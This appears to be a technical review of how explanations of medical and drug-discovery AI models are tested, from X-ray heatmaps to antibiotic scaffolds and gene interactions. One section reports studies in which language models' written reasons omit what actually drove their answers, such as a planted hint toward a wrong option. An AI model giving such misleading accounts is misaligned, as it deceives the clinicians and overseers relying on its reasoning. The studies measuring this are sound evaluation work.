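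A method that finds a bright mark planted in one corner may still miss a shortcut that is spread across the whole image. For example, a network might recognize a hospital by the overall contrast of its scans, which a heatmap has no good way to show.

Comparing several methods on the same prediction is much less work because it needs no special training, but the results are harder to interpret. The two sepsis explanations disagree because they use different baselines, even though both are correct. Agreement can be just as misleading if the methods share a weakness. For example, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient both use the image's own values as a multiplier, so both can reproduce the outline of a digit regardless of what the network learned about it.

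### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Many medical studies check heatmaps against the areas that experts mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap (saliency) methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how well people agree. The researchers measured how much each heatmap overlapped the outlined area and how often its hottest point fell inside the outline (the hit rate). They counted only X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding.

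Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average hit rate was 29.4% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. It did worst on lung lesions, and small or irregular findings were generally harder to locate. Heatmaps could be poor even when the model was accurate. The model detected devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time. On two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines better than the radiologists did.

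When a heatmap misses the device, the heatmap may be inaccurate, or the model may have relied on something else, such as the dressings and wires that often accompany devices. Saporta and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish these cases. They worry most that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a faulty heatmap, but in the second case the heatmap correctly reveals a confounder.

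The same ambiguity applies when heatmaps match experts' judgments. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, although 9% of the heatmaps visibly highlighted artifacts. Both results measure plausibility, and the *PulmoX-Net* clinicians rated only heatmaps for correct predictions. Rudin warns against showing explanations for the correct label alone, and gives an example in which a photograph's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "flute".

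### Testing what changes the answer

Hiding parts of the X-ray can help show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, hid them one at a time and recorded how much the answer changed each time. They then compared the resulting map with the model's attention, a measure of how heavily it weights each part of the image, which developers often display as a heatmap.

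For the basic version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the correlation between the attention each patch received and its effect on the answer was −0.098 on 474 images, where 1 would mean the same ranking of patches and 0 no relationship. Patches inside the radiologists' boxes accounted for 14.8% of the effect on the answer but only 8.7% of the attention. The model therefore relied on the marked area more than its heatmap suggested, so at least part of the mismatch between the heatmap and the boxes came from the heatmap misrepresenting what the model used. Most of the effect still came from outside the boxes, so the model may also have relied on the wrong parts of the image.

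Integrated Gradients did no better, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 for the three versions of MedGemma. On a second dataset, the correlation for attention was about 0.06. These results suggest that the heatmaps have little to do with what changes the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost nothing for a heatmap to explain.

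One of the study's main results is that no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's heatmap inside the radiologists' outlines. That figure is less informative because an ordinary X-ray classifier that Sadanandan and Behzadan used as an example of success reached only 20.9%. The classifier's heatmaps did clearly beat shuffled ones, which is stronger evidence in their favor. The patch test also has the weakness that Poolpol and colleagues found, because it fills hidden patches with gray, though Sadanandan and Behzadan report that no other fill produced a positive correlation.

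A model can also rely on the right area in one hospital's images and not in another's. For CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, hiding the area radiologists had boxed weakened the answer much more than hiding a random area of the same size on one dataset, but made no clear difference on another. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing attribution methods on models of this type and found that none was consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, both popular for ordinary image classifiers, performed poorly.

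### The reasons that language models write

Language models can explain a diagnosis in fluent medical prose, which makes their explanations easy to read but does not make them faithful. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each fact in a question. One is the fact's effect on the answer, which they get by removing or changing the fact and calculating

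effect = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers move. For example, if a model chose one of two treatments 90% of the time before the change and 60% after it, D would be about 0.31. The other number is how often the model's reasons cite the fact as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the facts, so a score of 1 means that the reasons cite the facts in proportion to their effects.

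On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the ranking means little. One question concerned a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked for the best long-term treatment. These are three of the facts and their scores for Claude:

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
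|---|---|---|
| She was alert on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| She refused further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor reading these explanations would have checked the patient's vital signs and her refusal of treatment, but would not have known that her alertness affected the answer more than either.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 exam questions in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Deleting a step lowered the models' overall accuracy by one to five points. The researchers also report that it corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones,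 but the models had few wrong answers to correct.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026) used a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Overall, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal vessel near the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

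Cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* treats this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify those answers afterwards. The models may instead have used the concepts they cited. An easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use all of them and still answer correctly if any one is removed, like the alarm that responds to either lactate or blood pressure. Cited concepts also mattered more often on harder questions, which fits both explanations. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

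Different models in the September study also gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited overlapped. The low overlap may exaggerate how much their reasons differed. Even when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the overlap was only 3% to 14%, so the measure may often have counted different wordings as different concepts.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues avoided the problem of overlapping clues by adding a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer, much like a planted shortcut. ChatGPT then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint had clearly changed many of the answers, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half of the cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never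 did. In a hospital, the hint might be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, and the doctor would read a medical argument for that diagnosis without learning that the model had taken it from the letter.

This is the strongest evidence here that written reasons can hide what drove an answer, although it comes from exam questions with a very obvious hint. Afolabi and colleagues found almost no such effect from a subtler cue, in which the correct option in the example questions was always B. All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. More accurate models may not give more faithful reasons, since the oldest model in the study by Matton and colleagues had the highest faithfulness score.

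### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the black box computed, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor usually cannot tell which group a patient is in.

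An explanation that reproduces all of a model's predictions may still misstate how the model made them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race. Rudin prefers to call models fitted this way "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

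The argument is convincing against using a short explanation in place of the whole model, but weaker against narrower statements. For example, "With a urea of 5, this patient's predicted risk would be 12%" can be exactly true of a black box with 300 inputs, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model with that value. SHAP attributions can also be exact for a stated baseline, as in the sepsis example, even though the model cannot be rebuilt from them.

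Cinà and colleagues agree that people should use a simple, readable model whenever possible, but they think imperfect explanations can still be useful if people know how they fail. In their view, a doctor can judge whether a highlighted glucose value is a sensible reason for a prediction, because the value has a clear meaning, but cannot tell from a highlighted patch on a scan whether the model recognized a kidney or something else in the same place. If the explanation indicates that the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor may decide not to trust the prediction for that patient.

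That last use requires the explanation to be right about the patient in question. Cinà and colleagues also suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a clinical trial. This use tolerates more errors, because a developer can look at explanations for hundreds of patients, notice that many point to the same odd input, and then change that input to see whether the predictions change. A few misleading explanations would waste some of the developer's time, but a doctor who relied on one could send home a patient who should have stayed.

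## Testing explanations against known chemistry

When a heatmap on a scan misses the area a radiologist outlined, it is hard to tell whether the heatmap or the model is wrong. Explanations of molecular predictions raise the same difficulty, but for some families of drugs, decades of experiments have established which atoms are responsible for the effect. Researchers can therefore run known-answer tests, which compare a model's explanations for these drugs with the established chemistry.

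### Scaffolds and activity cliffs

A scaffold is the core structure that members of a drug family share. Penicillin and its relatives, the β-lactams, share a ring of three carbons and one nitrogen, and they block proteins that bacteria use to build cell walls. Fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin have two fused rings and a carboxylic acid group, and they stop bacteria from copying their DNA. Oxazolidinones have a five-membered ring and stop bacteria from making proteins. If a model predicts that penicillin is active, a chemist would expect the explanation to highlight the β-lactam ring.

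An activity cliff is a pair of nearly identical molecules, only one of which is active. The difference in activity must come from the few atoms the molecules don't share, so a good explanation should highlight those atoms.

When an explanation doesn't match known chemistry, the error may be in the model rather than the explanation. If the model identifies penicillins by a side chain that many of them share, a faithful explanation will highlight the side chain and fail the test.

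### The Queensland framework

In *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery*, Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg (2026) tested explanations from three models that predict antibiotic activity. They used 43,777 compounds that laboratories had tested against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. A compound counted as active if a concentration of 64 micrograms per milliliter or less stopped the bacteria from growing. Under this lenient cutoff, 67% of the compounds counted as active.

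Each model received the molecules in a different form. A random forest received counts of 85 chemical groups and had an average AUROC of 0.866. A sequence network received SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), and averaged 0.860. A graph network received the atoms and the bonds between them, and averaged 0.901.

To compare the explanations, the researchers cut each molecule into fragments at bonds that chemists can readily make or break, and gave each fragment a score. For the graph network, the score was

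P(active, whole molecule) − P(active, fragment masked)

If masking a fragment lowers the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.40, the fragment scores +0.50. For the sequence network, the researchers masked one atom at a time and added up the results within each fragment. For the forest, they assigned the SHAP value of each chemical group to the matching atoms and added up those values.

They then ran four tests on 300 activity cliffs, 100 from each of the three drug families. The first, scaffold recognition, measures the percentage of active molecules whose complete scaffold appears among the three highest-scoring fragments.

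The second, context sensitivity, has two parts. Scaffold sensitivity is the percentage of pairs for which

scaffold's score in the active molecule − scaffold's score in the inactive molecule > 0

Substructure specificity is the percentage of pairs in which a fragment found only in the inactive molecule has a negative score.

The third test checks whether a molecule's fragment scores agree with the model's prediction. A molecule passes if its average fragment score is positive when the model predicts activity, or negative when it predicts inactivity.

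The fourth measures stability across five versions of each model, trained on different parts of the data. It uses two correlations, averaged over all ten pairs of versions:

Pearson: r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here x and y are the scores that two versions give the same fragment, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all fragments, d is the difference between the fragment's two ranks, and n is the number of fragments. If two versions rank four fragments in the same order except that the top two are swapped, ρ is 0.8.

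| Test | Random forest | Sequence network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold recognition | 95.6% | 80.3% | 93.4% |
| Scaffold sensitivity | 91.6% | 75.2% | 68.8% |
| Substructure specificity | 80.9% | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreement with the prediction | 90.0% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| Stability of scores (Pearson) | 0.906 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Stability of ranking (Spearman) | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.696 |

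Scaffold recognition covers 137 different active molecules. The context tests cover 298 pairs, after excluding two fluoroquinolone pairs that lacked the required acid group. The sequence network's scaffold figure may be slightly too low, since its counts for the three families add up to 114 of 137, or 83.2%. It did worst on the fluoroquinolones, whose scaffold is split into two fragments that must both rank in the top three. Both did so in 45 of 64 molecules.

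The University of Queensland's *Using AI to tackle global superbug crisis* (2026) reports that the models differed significantly in their ability to explain what made a molecule active or inactive. They differed most clearly in scaffold sensitivity and on three pairs that the researchers examined in detail. Substructure specificity, the measure that Onawole and colleagues consider more useful to chemists, barely differed between models but varied much more between drug families, at 50% to 59% for β-lactams and 93% to 100% for fluoroquinolones.

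### What the four tests reward

The random forest performed best on four of the six measures, but Onawole and colleagues concluded that it was the least useful for working out how structure affects activity. In one oxazolidinone pair, it gave every fragment of the active molecule a positive score and every fragment of the inactive one a negative score, so its explanation mostly repeated the prediction.

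A method that ignores chemistry can do very well on these tests. If it gives every atom the same score, positive when the model predicts activity and negative when it doesn't, it gets 100% for scaffold sensitivity and for agreement with the prediction, as long as the predictions are right. It also passes substructure specificity whenever the inactive molecule has a fragment of its own. Larger fragments get more of the total score, so the method would often pass scaffold recognition too, and its ranking by size would be perfectly stable. Even a random ranking can pass scaffold recognition, since any one fragment in a molecule with four has a 75% chance of landing in the top three. The published results include no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of each score reflects chemical knowledge.

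A faithful explanation can also fail the agreement test. SHAP values measure contributions relative to a baseline, which here should be close to 0.67 because 67% of the compounds are active. If the forest gives a molecule a 60% chance of activity, it classifies the molecule as active, but the SHAP values add up to about −0.07.

The forest has another advantage in scaffold recognition, because chemists chose its inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery*, an earlier draft that the researchers posted with their preprint, notes that the 85 groups include one for lactams and calls this use of expert knowledge "chemical cheating". That seems harsh if the aim is a model that chemists can read, since inputs with familiar names make explanations easier to check. But the forest can represent a new antibiotic only in terms of those 85 groups, so a high score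 is weak evidence that it can reveal an unfamiliar scaffold.

The draft also shows how much the results depend on scoring choices:

| Scaffold recognition | Earlier draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| Sequence network | 0% | 80.3% |
| Graph network | 89.3% | 93.4% |

The sequence network had the same design and settings in both versions, but the draft used a different method to split the molecules and stricter matching. With looser matching, the network scored 41.3% in the draft. The draft's search for the scaffold also covered the forest's top seven features, but only the top three fragments for the networks.

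In the draft, the researchers set their own pass mark of 90% for scaffold recognition and called it an essential gatekeeper. The forest passed and the graph network narrowly missed, but the abstract says that the forest failed this test and that only the graph network was ready for deployment. The published version omits the pass marks and that verdict.

The published version also drops a questionable reward for variation. In the draft, 35% of the context-sensitivity score depended on how much the difference between the two scaffold scores varied from pair to pair. The researchers interpreted this variation as a sign of sophisticated chemical reasoning, but random errors in the scores would also produce it. For oxazolidinones, the graph network received the maximum score for variation, even though the scaffold scored higher in the active molecule in only 63% of pairs, where guessing would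 give 50%. The researchers checked whether the amount of variation differed between drug families, but the amount of random error can differ between families too. In the published version, they take nearly the opposite view, arguing that the two scores should ideally be similar because the scaffold is the same in both molecules. By that standard, the forest's 91.6% for scaffold sensitivity is not clearly a strength.

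Some of the activity cliffs may also be small, because the researchers required the two molecules to fall on opposite sides of the 64-microgram cutoff but set no minimum difference in strength. In their β-lactam example, the active molecule needed 64 micrograms per milliliter and the inactive one more than 100, so the true difference could be less than twofold. The inactive molecule has an oxime group in place of a carboxylic acid, but the fragmentation method left the oxime attached to the scaffold, so none of the explanations could separate the change that reduced activity from the ring that normally makes the drug work.

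The detailed examples offer some evidence for the graph network. In one pair of fluoroquinolones, the inactive molecule has a different group in place of the active molecule's small ring. The network gave that group a strongly negative score, which fits the known chemistry, but still wrongly predicted that the molecule was active. A chemist who saw the explanation might have questioned the prediction. However, Onawole and colleagues point out that with a new molecule, nobody would yet know that the prediction was wrong. The graph network's explanations were also the least stable, and its AUROC ranged from 0.768 to 0.984 across 25 training runs.

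### Benchmarks with labels set by a rule

In 2022, Rao and colleagues published an early benchmark for graph networks that measured how well attribution methods recovered known toxic groups and other curated structures. But a laboratory result may depend on more than the known structure. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, give the example of MUTAG, an older dataset on mutations, where a nitro group may not fully explain the label. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty about the correct explanation by writing the rule that labels the molecules.

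The B-XAIC benchmark contains 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks whose answers follow directly from the molecule's structure. Models have to detect boron, phosphorus, halogens, a double ring called indole, structures that often cause false alarms in drug screening, molecules with more than four rings, and rings with more than six atoms. If a molecule contains one boron atom, the correct explanation for a positive answer on the boron task is that atom.

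B-XAIC tests explanations in two ways. When only part of the molecule matters, it uses AUROC to measure how well the atom scores rank relevant atoms above the rest. When the structure being looked for is absent, no atom should stand out, and the explanation fails if any score is an outlier. A method that gave every atom the same score would pass the second test but get an AUROC of only 0.5 on the first. Chemists also need explanations for molecules without the structure, and a method that always highlights something could lead them to investigate an irrelevant group.

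Proszewska and colleagues report that B-XAIC exposed limitations in existing explanation methods. An explanation can recover the rule only if the model has learned it, so they also measured the models' accuracy. The best graph network detected phosphorus almost perfectly, but its macro F1 on large rings was only 0.70, so a poor explanation of its large-ring predictions could result from the model rather than the explanation method. Even on the easy tasks, a network might detect boron partly from the atoms that usually surround it.

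Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, set a harder problem using three cancer drug targets, the proteins CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6. For each protein, they defined a pharmacophore, a three-dimensional arrangement of features that helps a molecule bind. They labeled each molecule by whether it matched the pharmacophore and trained models on those labels. They then scored the models' explanations with PharmacoScore, the AUROC for ranking pharmacophore atoms above the others. As a simple baseline, they marked as important every atom in an aromatic ring, a common type of flat ring.

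| Explanation | CDK2 | CDK4 | CDK6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every aromatic atom | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost with SHAP | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Graph network with Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A baseline that marked the aromatic rings beat all six explanation methods on CDK2 and CDK4, but three of them beat it on CDK6.

The models were part of the problem. XGBoost predicted the pharmacophore labels with an AUROC of 0.900 on ordinary CDK2 test molecules, but this fell to 0.732 when the researchers slightly changed matching molecules so that they no longer fitted the pharmacophore. When the change was to the distance between two aromatic rings, the models were wrong about half the time. They had apparently learned that the rings mattered but not how far apart they had to be, so a faithful explanation could not have shown the whole pharmacophore.

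The pharmacophore also predicts activity imperfectly. Sułek and colleagues put the precision of the CDK2 pharmacophore at 73%, meaning that about 73% of matching molecules were active, compared with 67% of all the CDK2 molecules. Molecules can also bind in ways that a single pharmacophore leaves out.

Simple baselines can also be strong in work on activity cliffs. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) analyzed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small change, to see where on a molecule such changes affect potency. Scaffold size alone, without machine learning, ranked the positions where potency varied most with a score of 0.966 out of 1 for the top three, though identifying true activity cliffs was a different problem. An explanation that highlights a sensitive position may therefore add nothing to what could be predicted from the scaffold's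 size.

### Replacing fragments instead of erasing them

The graph network's explanations in the Queensland study depend on how the researchers masked a fragment. They set its atoms' properties to zero but left the atoms and bonds in place, so the network could still detect the fragment's shape. The network's training data also contained no molecules with such blank atoms. Black patches on an MRI scan cause a similar problem.

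In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues replace a fragment of the molecule with several realistic alternatives, instead of blanking it out, and average the predictions. Suppose a model gives a molecule a 95% chance of being active. Blanking out a fragment might lower this only to 90%, which suggests the fragment barely matters. If three realistic replacements give 80%, 25% and 15%, the average is 40%, and the fragment looks much more important.

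The researchers tested masking on pairs of molecules that shared a large part, and masked everything else. Perfect masking would make a model's predictions for the two molecules identical. In pairs whose differing parts were attached at a single point, the average difference in predicted solubility was 2.81 before masking. Setting atoms to zero reduced it to 2.08, and replacing fragments with ones from a database of real molecules reduced it to 1.68. Fragment replacement still left more than half of the original difference, and it worked on only 88% of these pairs, so the comparison is not exact.

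The masking method also affects how good an explanation appears. The researchers masked the atoms that each explanation method ranked as most influential and checked whether the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. These are two of the five explanation methods they tested:

| Property | Grad-CAM, zeroed | Grad-CAM, replaced | Integrated Gradients, zeroed | Integrated Gradients, replaced |
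|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme CYP2D6 | 84% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| Blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 | 79% | 72% | 84% | 56% |
| Dissolves in fat | 84% | 76% | 81% | 61% |
| Dissolves in water | 76% | 63% | 77% | 68% |
| Blocks hERG, a heart channel | 79% | 72% | 70% | 54% |

Grad-CAM still did clearly better than chance with realistic replacements. Integrated Gradients lost most of its advantage on the two enzymes and hERG, so its high scores there may have come largely from the unnatural molecules. Realistic replacements might also change the Queensland graph network's fragment scores, so it would be useful to repeat that analysis with them.

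Replacement molecules can also help chemists decide what to make next. Blocking hERG can disturb the heart's rhythm. In one molecule that the model predicted would block hERG, Grad-CAM highlighted a positively charged nitrogen group, which is common in hERG blockers. Janisiów and colleagues replaced this group with neutral ones and obtained similar molecules that the model predicted would not block hERG. A chemist could make one of these molecules and measure its effect on hERG.

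### Models that read molecules as text

Chemical language models work like those behind chatbots but read and write molecules as strings such as SMILES. Developers often explain them with maps of the attention between pairs of symbols. Lamens and Bajorath (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, judge these maps insufficient for a chemical interpretation. They describe a study that applied attention scores and a version of SHAP to a model predicting solubility in water. The explanations did not correspond to chemical groups that affect solubility, and seemed instead to reflect a molecule's similarity to those in the model's initial training data.

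Another study tested a model by scrambling its inputs instead of using an explanation method. Researchers trained the model to propose molecules that might bind to a protein, given the protein's sequence. It reproduced known active molecules even for proteins left out of its final round of training. When the researchers scrambled parts of the sequences, the model still worked as long as about 50% to 60% of a sequence remained intact, regardless of which parts. If it had learned which parts of a protein matter for binding, scrambling those parts should have harmed its performance more. The researchers concluded that the model relied on similarity and memorized molecules.

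An explanation of such a model that highlights a sensible chemical group could therefore mislead a chemist about what the model has learned. Lamens and Bajorath suggest that structural explanations may not help when predictions are purely statistical, and that uncertainty estimates might be more appropriate. They still see a use for counterfactuals, which are similar molecules with a different prediction, because chemists can test them.

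They also warn that many molecular explanations have no known answer to check against. In one of their examples, the model correctly classified a molecule as active, but one version of SHAP counted a ring in the molecule in favor of activity and another counted it against.

### From known drug classes to new ones

Recovering a known scaffold is much easier than discovering a new one. β-lactams, fluoroquinolones and oxazolidinones were among the most common antibiotic families in the Queensland data, so the models could learn from many examples of each. For a new class, the data may contain only a handful of active molecules, or none. The model may then rely on a superficial resemblance to known drugs, and the explanation could highlight that resemblance even if it is unrelated to how the new molecule works.

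Researchers could run a harder known-answer test by removing a whole family of antibiotics, such as the oxazolidinones, from the training data, then checking whether the model predicts that they are active and whether its explanations highlight the right ring. A random split does not test this, because close relatives of a test molecule usually remain in the training data. If the model failed to recognize the family, its explanations would be a poor basis for finding new classes. Success would give chemists better reason to try its suggestions, but they would still have to test the molecules in the laboratory. *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Wong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports such laboratory tests for a class found using explanations from graph networks.

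## Testing explanations with new experiments

A known-answer test shows only whether an explanation agrees with what scientists already know. A prospective test is a new experiment, planned before anyone knows the result, that could prove the explanation wrong. The antibiotic study by Wong and colleagues is a prominent example in drug discovery. Other researchers have used explanations to choose which genes to switch off in heart cells and which properties of DNA in the blood to measure in people with Alzheimer's disease.

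An experiment can succeed even if the explanation contributed little. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 molecules, an explanation highlights a ring that some of the top-ranked molecules share, and half of the molecules with that ring turn out to kill bacteria. Half of all the top-ranked molecules might have done so too. To find out, the team needs to test a second group of molecules with equally high scores, chosen without the explanation. Success is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, because an explanation that misdescribes the model could still highlight a useful ring.

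### An antibiotic class found through rationales

Wong and colleagues measured how well each of 39,312 compounds stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing, and whether it killed three types of human cell, taken from liver cancer, skeletal muscle and lung tissue. The team trained graph networks on these measurements and used the networks to score 12,076,365 compounds (Wong and Collins, *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, 2023). They kept the 3,646 that had high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and properties that suit a drug.

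The team then looked for the part of each molecule responsible for its score. A search algorithm removed atoms and bonds a little at a time and ran the network on what remained. For example, removing a side chain might lower a compound's score from 0.80 to 0.78, while removing a ring might lower it to 0.15. The search would then discard the side chain and keep the ring. The result was a small substructure, which the researchers call a rationale, that accounted for a large fraction of the score. Because a molecule can be cut down in a huge number of ways, the algorithm concentrated on the most promising ones, much as the Go program AlphaGo did with possible moves.

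If several compounds share a rationale, they may form a new class of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues computed rationales for 380 compounds and reported laboratory tests of 283. The active compounds were concentrated in the classes that the rationales suggested. The team focused on one rationale, shared by two compounds that worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), a common cause of hospital infections. One also reduced the amount of MRSA in mice with skin infections and in mice with thigh infections, which are harder to treat.

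These experiments confirmed that the compounds stop the bacteria, which could easily have turned out to be false. But that prediction came from the networks' scores and didn't need a rationale. The rationale adds the prediction that compounds containing the substructure are more likely to work than other compounds with the same score. Active compounds were concentrated in the predicted classes, which is some evidence for this, but the compounds with rationales may have had higher scores, because a compound gets a rationale only if a small part of it scores highly by itself.

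A cleaner experiment would pair each compound from a predicted class with one that had the same score but no rationale. If 30 of 100 compounds in the first group and 15 of 100 in the second were active, the rationales would have doubled the success rate. A chemist could also group the top-scoring compounds by scaffold, without using an explanation, to see whether the same class emerged. Lynn Silver, an outside expert whose comment appears with Wong and Collins's summary, thinks the system may well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening. That is a much easier standard to meet, because the scores alone could produce that improvement.

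When the study appeared in December 2023, the compounds had been tested in mice but not in people. Wong and Collins wanted predictions for more species of bacteria and for conditions closer to those in the body, such as the presence of blood proteins, before anyone judged the compounds' clinical potential. Many drugs stick to blood proteins, which can leave too little free drug to work.

### How iterative random forests find interactions

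Geneticists often want to know whether two genes affect a trait together. Epistasis means that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the simplest case,

heart mass = baseline + a × A + b × B + c × A × B + noise

where A is 1 if a person carries the first variant and 0 otherwise, and B does the same for the second. If a is 2 grams, b is 3 and c is 0, carrying both variants adds 5 grams. If c is 4, it adds 9. Testing every pair is slow, since 100,000 variants form about 5 billion pairs, as Tang points out in *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*. Groups of three or more are far more numerous.

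An iterative random forest searches for interactions in the structure of its trees. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, describe the method, which Yu helped to develop:

1. Grow an ordinary random forest and measure each input's importance.
2. Grow a new forest that gives the important inputs a better chance of being used at each fork, and repeat this step.
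3. Find sets of inputs that often occur on the same path through a tree.
4. Repeat the process on resampled data and keep only the sets that keep appearing.

Inputs on the same path are candidates for an interaction because the effect of a later fork can depend on the result of an earlier one. The algorithm finds frequent combinations quickly by picking paths at random and keeping only the inputs they share. Suppose one pair of genes is on 30% of paths and another is on 3%. Three randomly chosen paths will all contain the first pair 2.7% of the time and the second 0.0027% of the time. This turns a tenfold difference in frequency into a thousandfold one, so common combinations stand out without the algorithm having to list the rare ones.

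The reweighting did not reduce accuracy in Sanchez and Yu's examples. In a study of how human cells edit RNA, it raised the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, from 0.44 to 0.51. When researchers predicted which stretches of fruit fly DNA switch genes on, it matched the accuracy of ordinary random forests.

The fruit-fly study also produced 20 pairwise interactions, 80% of which were supported by published experiments. Sanchez and Yu cite this result in their case for prospective validation, but the experiments had already been done, so the comparison tests whether the method can recover known results. A match is also more likely for heavily studied proteins, because more of their interactions have been published. The method also proposed combinations of three and four inputs, which Sanchez and Yu describe as hypotheses for future experiments.

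### Gene pairs in thickened hearts

In the heart-muscle study, researchers went further and tested their candidates in living cells. They were studying hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber that raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death. They first tried to predict which people had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited form of the disease. Tang, who worked on the study, said the predictions were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, and that the labels were unreliable because many people with the disease had not been diagnosed. The team switched to predicting the mass of the chamber's muscle, which a neural network could measure from heart scans.

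Wang, Tang and colleagues used scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2023 preprint; journal version published in 2025). They ranked about 15 million genetic variants using two standard methods that assess each variant separately, then combined the top 1,000 from each list, which left 1,405 after removing duplicates. This cut the number of possible pairs from about 110 trillion to fewer than a million, but a pair could be missed if neither variant had much effect by itself.

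They then compared people with the heaviest and lightest heart muscle three times, using the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%. The forest classified about 55% of people correctly on average, against 50% for guessing, and did better than the other methods they compared. Even with 1,500 people, the standard error would be only about 1.3 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The model was too weak to tell a patient whether their heart was likely to thicken, but it was useful for narrowing down what to test.

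Individual variants were a poor guide because the signals were weak and neighboring variants tend to occur together, so a forest can use one in place of another. The researchers therefore grouped variants by their position near a gene. They scored each group by how often the forest used it to make each person's prediction, and kept the groups and pairs that were important at all three cutoffs. Three pairs remained, all involving CCDC141, a gene scientists know little about. Its partners were IGF1R (which affects growth and metabolism), TTN (a well-known heart-muscle gene), and a region near the gene TNKS.

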